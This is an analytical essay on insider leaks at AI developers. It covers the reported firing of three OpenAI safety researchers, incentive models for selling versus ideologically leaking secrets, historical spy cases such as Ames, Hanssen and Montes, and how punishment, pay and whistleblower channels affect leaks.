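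Balesni has said OpenAI dismissed him for talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Greenblatt had written an article urging the same, and Balesni sent executives a similar proposal. According to Punto Informatico, Balesni then removed confidential details from the proposal and shared it with Greenblatt, with OpenAI's permission. Balesni believes the company's real objection was that the three put safety ahead of its near-term interests.

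OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune, which published Forlini's article, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. This account is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard, unless the company objected to how he handled particular information rather than to his talking to METR.

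### Did any of them leak?

No public evidence establishes a leak or a motive for one. The accusations against the three also differ enough to need separate answers.

By Wang's account, her case involves no leak. She read something she should not have been able to see, and nobody has publicly accused her of passing it on. OpenAI has released no evidence that she did.

Korbak was authorised to talk to METR, so the question is whether he gave METR or Greenblatt something that his permission did not cover. Using Signal would not show that he did, because a permitted message sent through an unapproved app breaks a rule but is not a leak. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI regarded the app as unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings. Disappearing messages would help someone hide a leak by leaving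 investigators less to read, but someone who sets all their chats to disappear would use them too.

Whether Balesni leaked anything depends on what remained in the proposal after he edited it and on exactly what his managers had approved. An honest mistake about either would be careless but not a leak, which has to be deliberate.

The three offer one argument about the Astra article that outsiders can assess. They say they had no reason to leak the story because it undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible, since a rival who reads that Astra gained performance from a less readable design has a reason to copy it. But someone alarmed by the design might have hoped that publicity would stop it. The argument makes it somewhat less likely that they were the source but doesn't rule it out.

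Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), which carries the Wall Street Journal's article, describes the researchers as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. They had pursued this openly, through a published paper and proposals to executives, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that took up Wang's idea of "pacing" AI development. None of this is evidence that they leaked, but it is only weak evidence of their innocence, because Lemoine also argued his case inside the company before he went public.

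Since October, OpenAI has said it is finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, one of the letter's requests. METR has published weaknesses it found in an earlier version of OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not checked this. Neither development is relevant to what the three researchers did. OpenAI could clear up much of the dispute by saying what information it thinks left the company and how, though it has good reason not to describe the information if it really is secret.

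## Does the motive predict what is taken and who receives it?

An insider who wants money needs material that somebody will pay for, while one who wants to change a company's policy needs material that will persuade people. We can therefore expect them to take different files and give them to different recipients, and we can roughly predict which ones before looking at any case.

### What each motive calls for

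Buyers pay for what they can use, so the most saleable material is weights, code or a training method, and the best customer already has chips and engineers. Buyers will also pay more for material that nobody else has. A laboratory that buys a method for cutting training costs loses its advantage over rivals if the seller then posts the method online. Sellers therefore have a reason to keep quiet even apart from the fear of arrest, as do insiders who take a secret to a new job or a start-up.

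Exclusivity is hard to guarantee, however. A buyer can't check whether the seller has kept a copy to sell again. It also can't judge a secret method without seeing it, and after seeing it has less reason to pay. A job solves much of this problem, because the employer pays over several years and the new employee loses out if a competitor gets the same secret. That may be one reason the known mercenary cases at AI developers mostly involve a job or a start-up rather than a cash sale.

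An insider trying to change opinion has little use for a training method, which would mean nothing to most readers. A contract, an executive's email or a test result that contradicts the company's public statements would be much more useful. The insider would naturally go to a journalist, a campaign group or a regulator, who can check the document and act on it. This insider also has a reason to leave out technical secrets, since a leak that helps a rival is easier to condemn.

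An insider who believes in open access wants people to have the model itself, so they will probably publish the weights and code for anyone to download. Documents about the model would be a poor substitute, and giving the weights to one buyer would not make them public.

An insider loyal to a foreign state should behave like one who sells secrets to it. In both cases, the state wants whatever it lacks, and wants it kept secret because publication would help its rivals and warn the owner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba out of conviction, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, as examples of the same route of attack. Both passed secrets to one foreign government and hid this from everyone else.

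### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A seller acts if

pV > qL

where p is the chance that the buyer pays, V is the price, q is the chance that somebody identifies the seller, and L is what the seller would then lose. L includes the job, any shares in the company and perhaps several years of freedom, all converted into dollars.

Suppose p is 0.8, V is $5 million, q is 0.3 and L is $20 million. The expected gain is $4 million and the expected loss is $6 million, so the insider doesn't sell. If the price rises to $20 million, the expected gain rises to $16 million and the expected loss stays at $6 million, so the insider sells. The break-even price is $7.5 million.

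On RAND's scale of attackers, a crime syndicate or industrial spy could not afford the break-even price, and a standard state operation could barely afford it. Only a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states could easily pay $20 million.

Real sellers have settled for far less. Aldrich Ames first sold CIA secrets for $50,000. Even if he was certain of payment and valued his career and freedom at only $5 million, the model implies that he put his chance of getting caught below 1%. He may have, but he was also close to bankruptcy, and the model doesn't account for $50,000 being worth more to someone in that position than to someone with savings. It also leaves out conscience, which probably stops most employees before they weigh the money against the risk.

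For someone who leaks out of belief, the condition is

B > qL

where B is the value the person places on the leak's effect. With the same q and L, B has to exceed $6 million. That sounds like a lot, but no buyer has to find the money. Someone who sincerely thought that a model might kill thousands of people could put B at $1 billion.

At that value, deterrence fails. The expected loss is at most L, even when the leaker is certain to be caught, so anyone whose B is greater than L will leak. Multiplying the penalty by ten would raise L to $200 million, still far below $1 billion. A seller could in principle be equally hard to deter, but only if a buyer offered more than the seller had to lose.

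Doubt that a leak will work can deter people whom punishment would not. Suppose an employee would value the end of a project at $100 million but thinks a leak has only a 5% chance of ending it. B is then $5 million, less than the expected loss.

Leakers who name themselves raise q to 1. In the example this raises the expected loss from $6 million to $20 million, so an employee with a B of $10 million would leak anonymously but not openly. Naming oneself can also raise B by making the leak more credible, and it adds little to the expected loss if the employer would probably find the source anyway. If q is already 0.9, the increase is only $2 million. Edward Snowden and Blake Lemoine both seem to have been in roughly that position. Snowden's employer was already looking for him when the first article appeared, and Lemoine had sent Google's executives his argument about LaMDA before he published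 anything.

### Why steal what a company can hire?

A company that wants a rival's methods can often hire someone who knows them. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese market, describes employers as bidding for researchers' "recipes", such as how large to make a model, how to mix its training data and which tricks matter. One recruiter estimated that about 200 people in China could lead a large training run.

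American companies have reportedly offered such people enormous sums. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cites a New York Times report that Meta agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, $250 million over four years. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called the report of Tulloch's offer "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned Meta down at first but joined a few months later, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Google DeepMind has offered top researchers $20 million a year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI battle for superstar AI talent, shelling out millions*.

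These figures need some caution because much of the pay is in shares, which can lose value, and because Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who reportedly got a $100 million bonus for joining Meta, called the story "fake news". But the general level of pay is not in much doubt, and it is high outside the United States too. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the top packages in China at 20 million yuan a year, or about $2.8 million. It also reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team within a year, about 30 of them for Tencent.

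The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that employers bid for AI talent according to how much they would lose if a rival hired the person instead. A buyer of stolen secrets might reason the same way, but hiring is legal and a new employee can keep producing ideas.

In the model, high pay discourages a sale in two ways. First, it gives the insider a better alternative. Selling secrets for $20 million leaves an expected gain of $10 million after subtracting the risk, while Google DeepMind's reported offer is worth twice that in a single year. Second, high pay raises L. A researcher who expects to earn $20 million a year for the next four years has $80 million to lose, so the expected loss is $24 million, which exceeds the $16 million expected gain from the sale.

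Few researchers are offered nine-figure contracts. Fortune (2025) put research scientists' pay at Meta between $305,000 and $581,000 a year, depending on seniority. Contractors and the engineers who maintain computer systems may have wide access and no prospect of a nine-figure offer. Linwei Ding took Google's files around the time a Beijing start-up was preparing to offer him about $14,000 a month. Hiring is also a poor option for a government whose offers most researchers would refuse. Paid theft is therefore most likely where lawful hiring works poorly, because the insider isn't a top researcher or the buyer isn't an acceptable employer.

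Hiring also can't lawfully supply everything a thief could take. A new employee brings skills and experience, but not weights or code, and has to keep a former employer's confidential methods secret. Recruitment therefore replaces only some thefts, and it creates opportunities for others. Wallstreetcn reports that candidates have quietly explained their team's methods to a competitor during interviews, and calls interviews the most common way technical details leak. Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), which adds that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI.

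### Is publication worse than a private sale?

Publishing material spreads it further than selling it and cannot be undone, although a buyer may later publish or resell it. The damage still depends on what the material is and who would otherwise have bought it.

Publishing the weights of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon is probably much worse than selling them to a large state. The state would already have biologists. Publication would give the model to everyone with enough computing power, including people who have no other source of expert help.

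A general training method is a harder case. An insider who sells it to one government gives that government an advantage over everybody else, while an insider who publishes it also gives it to that government's competitors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that people disagree sharply about whether society gains or loses when such broad improvements spread. They are more worried about some techniques for improving a model after its main training, because these are cheap enough for a small team or even one person to apply to freely available models.

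Secretly selling information about a company's security flaw could easily do more harm than leaking it to the press, because a developer that reads about the flaw in a newspaper can fix it. If the developer never hears of the sale, the flaw stays open for the buyer. A leaked contract or internal email may embarrass the company without harming the public at all.

A seller's secrecy protects the public in some cases and harms it in others. An ideological leaker can do harm despite good intentions, since someone who publishes weights to benefit humanity also gives them to criminals.

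### Do the known cases fit?

The table sets the predictions against cases from government and from AI and related companies.

| Case | Main motive | Material | Recipient, actual or intended | Do the predictions fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Gain | Chip, network and supercomputer designs | His own start-up | Mostly, but he advertised his plan to investors |
| Li, xAI | Gain, if the allegations are true | Source code | OpenAI, according to xAI | Yes, if the allegations are true |
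| Levandowski, Google | Gain | A document about self-driving cars | His own start-up, then Uber | Yes |
| Montes, US military intelligence | Conviction | Classified intelligence | Cuba | Yes |
| Pollard, US Navy | Loyalty to Israel at the start | Classified documents | Israel | Yes, except that he took a salary |
| Manning, US Army | Changing opinion | More than 700,000 documents | The public, through WikiLeaks | Recipient yes, material only partly |
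| Snowden, NSA contractor | Changing opinion, perhaps with a grievance | A disputed number of documents, possibly 1.5 million | Journalists | Recipient yes, material only partly |
| Source of the Dragonfly story, Google | Changing opinion, by the source's own account | Internal documents | The Intercept | Yes |
| Lemoine, Google | Concern for an AI system | Transcript of conversations | The public | Yes |
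| Teixeira, Air National Guard | Recognition | Classified reports | A small chat group | No, he fits none of the four types |
| Person who posted LLaMA | Unknown | Weights | The public | Can't tell |
| Employee of Mistral's customer | Unknown | Weights | The public | Can't tell |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI | None established | OpenAI has not said | An outside safety organisation, according to the Wall Street Journal | Can't tell, because nobody has shown that they leaked |

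Motive predicts the recipient well. The insiders who wanted gain intended the material for a competitor or their own company, those who wanted to change opinion took it to the press or the public, and the two who served another state kept it secret.

Motive predicts what is taken less well than who receives it. Manning and Snowden each needed only a limited number of revealing documents, but copied in bulk. Copying is easy, and collecting everything at once is safer than going back for more. An insider's access may therefore predict what they will take as well as their motive does. Snowden's leak fits the prediction better if one counts only what he gave to journalists.

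Ding's plan had a different weakness, because a founder has to tell investors what the company can do. His pitch to them helped expose him. A seller with only one buyer can keep the whole affair secret.

Nobody knows the motives behind the two leaks of weights. Both look exactly like the work of people who believe in open models, but inferring the motive from the leak would make the test circular. The same problem affects other rows to some extent. One reason to think Manning was not a mercenary is that she gave the documents away, so it is hardly surprising that this "ideological" leaker chose a public recipient. Cases where evidence of the motive predates the leak are better tests. Ding's messages to a recruiter and Lemoine's appeal to Google's managers are evidence of this kind, and both cases fit reasonably well, but two is a small sample.

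### Ordinary press leaks

Many leaks to the press are neither sold nor motivated by a cause. For example, an employee tells a reporter when a product will launch or which executive is about to leave. The most detailed account of such leaks, *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), concerns the US government and draws on interviews with journalists and officials and on records Pozen requested from the government.

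David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, asks why the government has so rarely prosecuted leakers, when American law provides severe punishments for leaking and every modern president has denounced it. The government brought only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act, eight of them under President Obama by the usual count. The standard explanation is that leakers are hard to find and that a trial might expose more secrets.

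Pozen thinks the government could stop many more leaks, but that senior officials benefit from tolerating them. Officials sometimes plant a story by anonymously giving a reporter secret information with full approval. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, readers could guess that the remaining anonymous stories were official. Tolerating some real leaks keeps each story's source uncertain. It also reassures Congress and the press that they will hear about some of what the government does in secret. Pozen coins the word "pleaks" for the many disclosures that are neither clearly authorised nor clearly forbidden, and argues that informal penalties keep most of them within bounds.

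Sagar (2013), a political scientist then at Princeton, replied that Pozen underestimates the legal, technological and political limits on what the government can do. The two explanations are compatible, since officials may tolerate leaks partly because stopping them would be difficult. The increase under Obama fits Sagar's view slightly better if digital records had made sources easier to trace, though a change of policy could also explain it.

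Under the model, even a weak motive can explain these leaks. If the chance of identification is 1% and the employee would lose $500,000 in pay and shares, the expected loss is only $5,000. The pleasure of being well informed or the hope that a story will help one's team win an argument over computing power could outweigh that.

AI companies probably have their own pleaks, or semi-authorised leaks, because executives want favourable coverage and don't always write down what staff may tell reporters. A company can dismiss someone without a trial, so it has less excuse than the government for leaving leaks unpunished. But if it punishes embarrassing leaks and not flattering ones, a dismissed employee can plausibly argue that confidentiality was not the real reason.

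## Which kind of insider is harder to detect?

A company might notice an insider before anything leaks, catch the leak in progress, or trace the source afterward. The same insider can be easy to detect at one of these stages and very hard to detect at another.

### Noticing the person beforehand

Mercenary insiders may be in debt or looking for another job, but an employer seldom sees either. An American company needs an employee's written permission to obtain a credit report, and people who apply to a rival usually keep quiet about it. Unexplained wealth is easier to see, but it appears only after the insider has made a first sale.

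An ideological motive is often more visible than a mercenary one, because people who think their employer is doing something wrong tend to argue about it in meetings or sign petitions. Blake Lemoine sent Google's executives his case for LaMDA's sentience two months before he published the transcript. Contact with journalists or campaigners is harder to see because it usually happens on personal phones. It is also part of some people's jobs, as it was for Tomek Korbak at OpenAI.

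A developer is more likely to know what an ideological insider believes than what a mercenary insider wants. Knowing the belief is of limited help in identifying a leaker, because many colleagues who share it will never leak anything.

Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe how a troubled employee becomes dangerous. Their "critical path" starts with predispositions, such as a drinking problem, difficulty getting on with people, a history of breaking rules or ties to the organisation's adversaries. Stresses such as a death in the family, a bad performance review or debt then aggravate these weaknesses. The person starts to worry colleagues, for example by picking fights or ignoring security rules. Managers either do nothing or react so harshly that they make things worse, and eventually the person acts against the organisation.

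One of Shaw and Sellers's examples is a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and afterwards said its security staff had driven him to it by humiliating him. Shaw and Sellers think the risk grows as these factors accumulate, but that a good response from the employer can prevent an attack.

The model doesn't distinguish between motives, since stress and bad management could lead someone either to sell information or to give it to a reporter. The model fits Chelsea Manning, whom Shaw and Sellers discuss, and Jack Teixeira, whose supervisors repeatedly caught him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job.

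The evidence for the model comes from people who went on to do harm. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave secret information to a foreign government. This figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for colleagues who never spied, because most people have a bad experience at work sooner or later. Shaw and Sellers themselves write that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established".

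Hindsight can also make ordinary facts look like warnings. Shaw and Sellers treat Ana Montes's summers in Puerto Rico and college year in Madrid as a possible indicator, but plenty of American students have done the same. They also count contact with risky groups before the person was hired as an indicator, even if the contact was for work. If a developer classed AI safety nonprofits as risky groups, it would flag researchers it had hired for their experience there.

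### How many innocent people does an indicator flag?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an AI developer has 4,000 staff and that two of them will leak something. Its security team has an indicator that catches 80% of future leakers and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. On average it flags 1.6 leakers, along with 5% of the other 3,998 people, which is about 200. The share of flagged people who are leakers is

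1.6 / (1.6 + 200) ≈ 0.8%

More than 99% of the people on the list are innocent, even though the indicator is probably better than any real one. For half the people on the list to be leakers, the indicator could flag only one or two innocent people in the whole company.

Now suppose the indicator is voicing safety concerns, and that 30% of the other staff voice them. That is plausible at an AI company, where hundreds of people may sign a single petition. The security team would have to investigate about 1,200 innocent people, and only about one in 750 of those flagged would be a leaker. Investigating so many people could also frighten staff into silence.

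| Indicator | Leakers flagged, out of 2 | Others flagged, out of 3,998 | Leakers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of leakers and flags 5% of others | 1.6 | About 200 | 0.8% |
| Voicing safety concerns (80% of leakers, 30% of others) | 1.6 | About 1,200 | 0.13% |
| Two unrelated indicators, each as good as the one in the top row | 1.3 | About 10 | 11% |

Even 0.13% is a high estimate, because it assumes that 80% of leakers voice concerns first, and a mercenary has no particular reason to. If leakers voice concerns only as often as their colleagues do, someone who speaks up is as likely to leak as a person picked at random, which in this example is one in 2,000.

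Requiring two indicators instead of one helps a lot if they are unrelated, although it raises the share of leakers missed from 20% to 36%. In practice, indicators often have a common cause. A divorce, for example, can lead to debt, heavy drinking and quarrels at work.

The CIA ran into this problem in 1988 while trying to find out whether the KGB had a spy in a CIA office. An investigator reviewed 90 employees and came up with ten suspects, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994). The investigator complained of "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out.

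### Catching the leak as it happens

Evidence of job-hunting is more useful to a security team when the search ends in a resignation, because the team then knows which weeks to check. CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, studied the timing of thefts in 48 cases where insiders stole intellectual property and were prosecuted in the United States. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) reports that 56% of the insiders stole material within a month of leaving, and that 65% had already accepted another job or started a competing business by the time of the theft.

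Moore and colleagues found two patterns. In 27 cases the insider acted mostly alone, often taking material from a project they had worked on and seemed to regard as theirs. These insiders did little planning, and only 22% actively deceived their employer. In the other 21 cases a leader recruited people into a larger scheme, such as starting a rival company. Of these, 71% involved planning more than a month before the insider left, and 43% involved deception.

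Colleagues have more chances to notice a scheme like that. An engineer who copies some old code on their last Friday at work, and sees nothing wrong with it, may behave as they would on any other Friday.

The 56% is the share of known thieves who stole near their departure, so it doesn't mean that most people who resign steal something. It may also be too high, because companies check departing employees more carefully than those who stay. Moore and colleagues warn that nobody can confidently generalise from their cases. Linwei Ding does not fit the pattern, since he was still working at Google eight months after he finished taking its files.

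Debt and unexplained wealth reveal little about when a leak will happen. Open dissent doesn't reveal much either, because an ideological insider may have no plans to leave the company. A new military contract or a controversial release might prompt some people to act, though. The company's monitoring won't detect an insider who contacts a journalist from a personal phone.

How easily monitoring can detect an insider depends more on the material taken than on the motive. An engineer who copies an entire code base creates far more traffic than one who photographs a memo, so the typical theft for gain should be easier to notice than the typical press leak. But Manning and Edward Snowden also copied in bulk, and nobody stopped them.

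In the CERT study, almost three-quarters of thieves had authorised access to what they stole, and 79% stole from their own area of work. According to a chapter on CERT's research published by InformIT, such theft is very hard to tell apart from ordinary work.

Non-technical employees discovered 72% of the thefts for which Moore and colleagues could establish who made the discovery. In one case, a thief's former co-workers saw him demonstrating a slightly altered version of his old employer's software at a trade show. Moore, Mundie and Collins point out in *A System Dynamics Model for Investigating Early Detection of Insider Threat Risk* that many organisations nevertheless leave insider threats almost entirely to their IT staff.

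The CERT study can't establish whether ideological insiders are harder to catch in the act, because it covers theft for business advantage, not leaks to the press. In 12 of the 48 cases, the insider meant to benefit a foreign government or company, and Moore and colleagues attribute this to loyalty to a native country. That may be right for some of these insiders, but others may, like Ding, have acted mainly to advance their careers.

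### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

Money is most useful to investigators after a leak, because payments leave records with dates and amounts, but investigators still have to check them. Aldrich Ames began selling CIA secrets to Moscow in April 1985, and the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994, although the signs were obvious. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year but bought a Jaguar and paid cash for a $540,000 house. While he was posted to Rome from 1986 to 1989, he and his wife had phone bills of $5,000 a month, and a supervisor recalled that he was drunk about three times a week.

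According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Ames let colleagues believe that his Colombian wife came from a rich family, and the CIA accepted this false story. Meanwhile, the CIA spent a year investigating another employee who was spending more than their salary, and found that the money had come from a spouse's inheritance. That investigation took up much of the time of the only investigator assigned to find out why the CIA was losing its Soviet sources.

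Ames also passed a polygraph in 1986, although FBI specialists who looked at the charts in 1993 thought he had reacted deceptively. The CIA renewed its search in 1991, and the next year investigators noticed that Ames had deposited cash in his bank accounts soon after lunches with a Soviet diplomat. The CIA had approved those lunches because it thought he was trying to recruit the diplomat.

Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow during three periods between 1979 and 2001. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), a study of the Montes case, reports that he received more than $600,000. He spent less conspicuously than Ames and hid his name even from the Russians. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported that Hanssen had unexplained cash at home, but nobody followed up. The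 FBI later focused on an innocent CIA officer. It identified Hanssen in 2000, after a former Russian intelligence officer sold it a file that included a recording of Hanssen's voice.

Ana Montes agreed to work for Cuba in December 1984 and joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) the following year. She took no salary from the Cubans and lived alone in a modest flat, so she had no unexplained wealth. She memorised what she read and wrote it down afterwards, and never carried classified documents out of the building. She met her handlers every two or three weeks, usually in restaurants. The DIA gave her a series of promotions and awards.

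Montes's beliefs were on record before her spying was discovered. In 1986 an official suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed American policy in Nicaragua. She answered that citizens have a right to disagree with their government, and the DIA let her keep her access. That was reasonable given what it knew, since most people who opposed the policy were not spies. But Montes took care not to voice her political views at work, so open dissent would have been little use as a warning sign for most of her career.

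A colleague reported Montes again in 1996, this time with more specific reasons. Cuban jets had shot down two small planes belonging to an exile group. The day before, Montes had arranged for American officials to meet a delegation just back from Havana, and a member of the delegation then publicly said Washington was partly to blame. The colleague had also heard that Montes left the Pentagon early during the crisis after an upsetting phone call. A DIA investigator interviewed her and could not confirm the suspicion.

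By 1998 investigators knew that Cuba had an agent in the American government who had travelled to Guantánamo Bay. They thought the agent probably worked at the CIA. In 2000 the DIA investigator who had interviewed Montes four years earlier learned of the clues and connected them to her. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. An official told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

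| | Ames | Hanssen | Montes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | About $2.5 million | More than $600,000 | No salary |
| Recipient | Soviet Union, then Russia | Soviet Union, then Russia | Cuba |
| Time before arrest | Nearly 9 years | More than 20 years, with long breaks | More than 16 years |
| Main signs missed | Spending, drinking, unreported meetings | Unexplained cash | Political views, a colleague's suspicions |
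| What identified them | Bank deposits that matched meetings | A file bought from a Russian | Clues about an unidentified Cuban agent |

### Does secrecy depend on the motive or the recipient?

Montes, who acted from conviction, lasted longer than Ames, one of the two men who wanted money. If conviction made people careless or eager for attention, we would expect her to have been caught much sooner than either man. Manning and Snowden, who also acted at least partly from conviction, were each found out less than a year after they started copying files. The obvious difference is that they gave their material to people who would publish it, while Montes gave hers to Cuba, which kept it secret.

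The recipient therefore seems to matter more than the motive. Five famous cases are thin evidence, and the two factors are connected, because anyone who wants to change public opinion has to go public. Motive also matters separately, because Ames's deposits helped investigators identify him, while Montes left no such trail. An unpaid insider with a discreet recipient should be the hardest to detect, although Hanssen lasted even longer than Montes by hiding his name and stopping for years at a time.

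A state can also protect its source in ways the insider can't manage alone. The KGB spread false explanations for the CIA's losses and made CIA sources it had already arrested appear to be free. But someone in the state's intelligence service may betray the insider, as a former Russian officer betrayed Hanssen. An AI developer has no spies in foreign intelligence services, so it would probably have to wait for a government to warn it.

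A rival company usually has more trouble than a state hiding that it received leaked material, because it has to hire people openly, sell products and answer subpoenas. A start-up may also expose itself when it looks for investors, as Ding's did.

When secrets appear in the press, the company knows at once that it has a leak, but it may never learn who was responsible. Nobody has publicly named the source of the Dragonfly story or of Meta's chatbot rules. Evidence of contact with the reporter would greatly help identify the leaker, but it is often on a personal phone. To look for such evidence, OpenAI asked three researchers to unlock their phones.

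Open dissent is weak evidence of leaking, even at this stage. Suppose 30 people could have opened a leaked memo and one of them leaked it. If 80% of leakers and 30% of other people voice concerns, about nine of the 29 innocent people will have done so. Any given dissenter then has about an 8% chance of being the source, compared with 3% for someone picked from the list at random. The company would be justified in questioning a dissenter, but not in presuming that person leaked the memo.

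### Leaks that nobody counts

A leak to a newspaper becomes public when the newspaper reports it, but a secret sale may never be counted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI developers suffer ten press leaks and ten secret sales in the same period. If outsiders learn of nine of the press leaks but only one of the sales, press leaks will look nine times as common in the public record, even though both happened equally often.

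Companies also keep quiet about many of the leaks they discover. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) cites a survey in which organisations said they had handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. A developer that depends on investors' confidence has reason to do the same.

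Known cases probably overrepresent clumsy insiders. Drinking, boasting and lavish spending are likely to be more common among spies who get caught than among those who don't. One counterintelligence official who discussed Montes thought that investigators only really catch "the dumb spies", but that is too harsh on the investigators, since neither Montes nor Hanssen was stupid. The nine, 16 and 20 years that these three lasted may also underestimate how long a careful spy can keep going, because they exclude spies who were never found.

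## What prevents each kind of leak?

A careful insider can go unnoticed for years, so an AI developer also needs to make its staff less willing or less able to leak. Punishment, pay, lawful ways to report danger and good management all affect willingness, but how well each works depends on the insider's motive. Limits on access reduce what people can take, regardless of motive.

### Punishment

One of the two charges that prosecutors brought against Linwei Ding under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 was economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831), which carries up to 15 years in prison. The thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. The benefit doesn't have to be financial, so an engineer who gives weights to a state out of loyalty commits the same crime as one who sells them. Intent can be hard to prove, as prosecutors found when a judge threw out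 Ding's espionage convictions.

For the second charge, ordinary theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832), prosecutors must prove that the thief intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and that the thief intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. The person who benefits doesn't have to be the thief, so a thief who makes no money can still be guilty.

Suppose an engineer puts her employer's model weights online for free because she believes nobody should own them. She probably knows that start-ups will run the model instead of paying her employer for access. That knowledge is enough to meet the law's injury requirement, but prosecutors must also prove that she intended someone else to benefit economically. They could argue that she published the weights so that other people could use them for free. That argument would be much harder to make about an insider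 who leaks a safety test to warn people. The Justice Department acknowledges in its manual for prosecutors that the charge doesn't fit someone who doesn't intend anyone to gain economically.

One old case suggests that prosecutors will bring the charge even when the leaker gives the secrets away. Igor Serebryany, a student, worked for a company that copied documents for the satellite broadcaster DirecTV's lawyers. Apparently without being paid, he sent secrets about DirecTV's access cards to websites used by people who pirated its channels. He pleaded guilty in 2003, so no court had to rule on whether the pirates' potential savings on subscriptions were enough to support the charge.

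A company can also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It only has to show that the person disclosed a secret they had a duty to keep, not that anyone was meant to profit. But hardly any employee could pay for the loss of a leading model.

The Espionage Act has no public-interest defence. Chelsea Manning's judge ruled before the trial that her reasons for leaking were mostly irrelevant to whether she was guilty, though they could affect her sentence. Canada's official secrets law lets some defendants argue that the public interest in a disclosure outweighed the harm. Such a defence might give leakers a reason to disclose narrowly and stand trial. Edward Snowden has said he would return to the United States if he could explain his reasons to a jury. But the defence might also encourage insiders to judge the damage alone, often without knowing what else the secret would reveal.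 This matters to AI companies mainly where they do classified work.

Punishment is most likely to deter mercenary insiders, because they weigh one personal gain against another. In the incentive model set out earlier, it can't deter people who value a leak's effect more than everything they stand to lose. Even for mercenaries, longer sentences may add little deterrence. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, that the chance of getting caught deters crime much more than the severity of the sentence does. His evidence comes from ordinary crime, but it suggests that an AI developer would gain more from better access logs than from harsher laws.

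### Pay and equity

AI developers pay many employees partly in shares that they earn over several years, which gives those employees more to lose by leaking. This incentive not to leak disappears once an employee has earned and sold the shares, as xAI says Xuechen Li did shortly before he resigned. Contractors often have no shares, and a rival can compensate a new recruit for the shares they give up.

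OpenAI used equity to control what former employees said. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it or mention the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over those shares. Within days the company told former employees that it would not enforce the terms, and released most of them from the promise.

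Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had resigned that April because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign and was ready to lose his shares, which The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million, the great majority of his wealth. In the end, OpenAI let him keep them.

Kokotajlo wanted to be free to criticise the company, which is different from wanting to leak its secrets. His case still illustrates that financial pressure may do little against strong conviction. It can't show how often the pressure works, because nobody hears from the people who signed and kept quiet.

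A ban on criticism also adds little protection for secrets, since confidentiality agreements already cover them. It mostly suppresses opinions and can give staff a new grievance. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make such reports.

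Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, now takes the opposite approach. If the company offers anyone an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause cannot prevent that person from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

### Lawful ways to report danger

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which six of them signed anonymously. The group argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, whereas many of the AI dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal.

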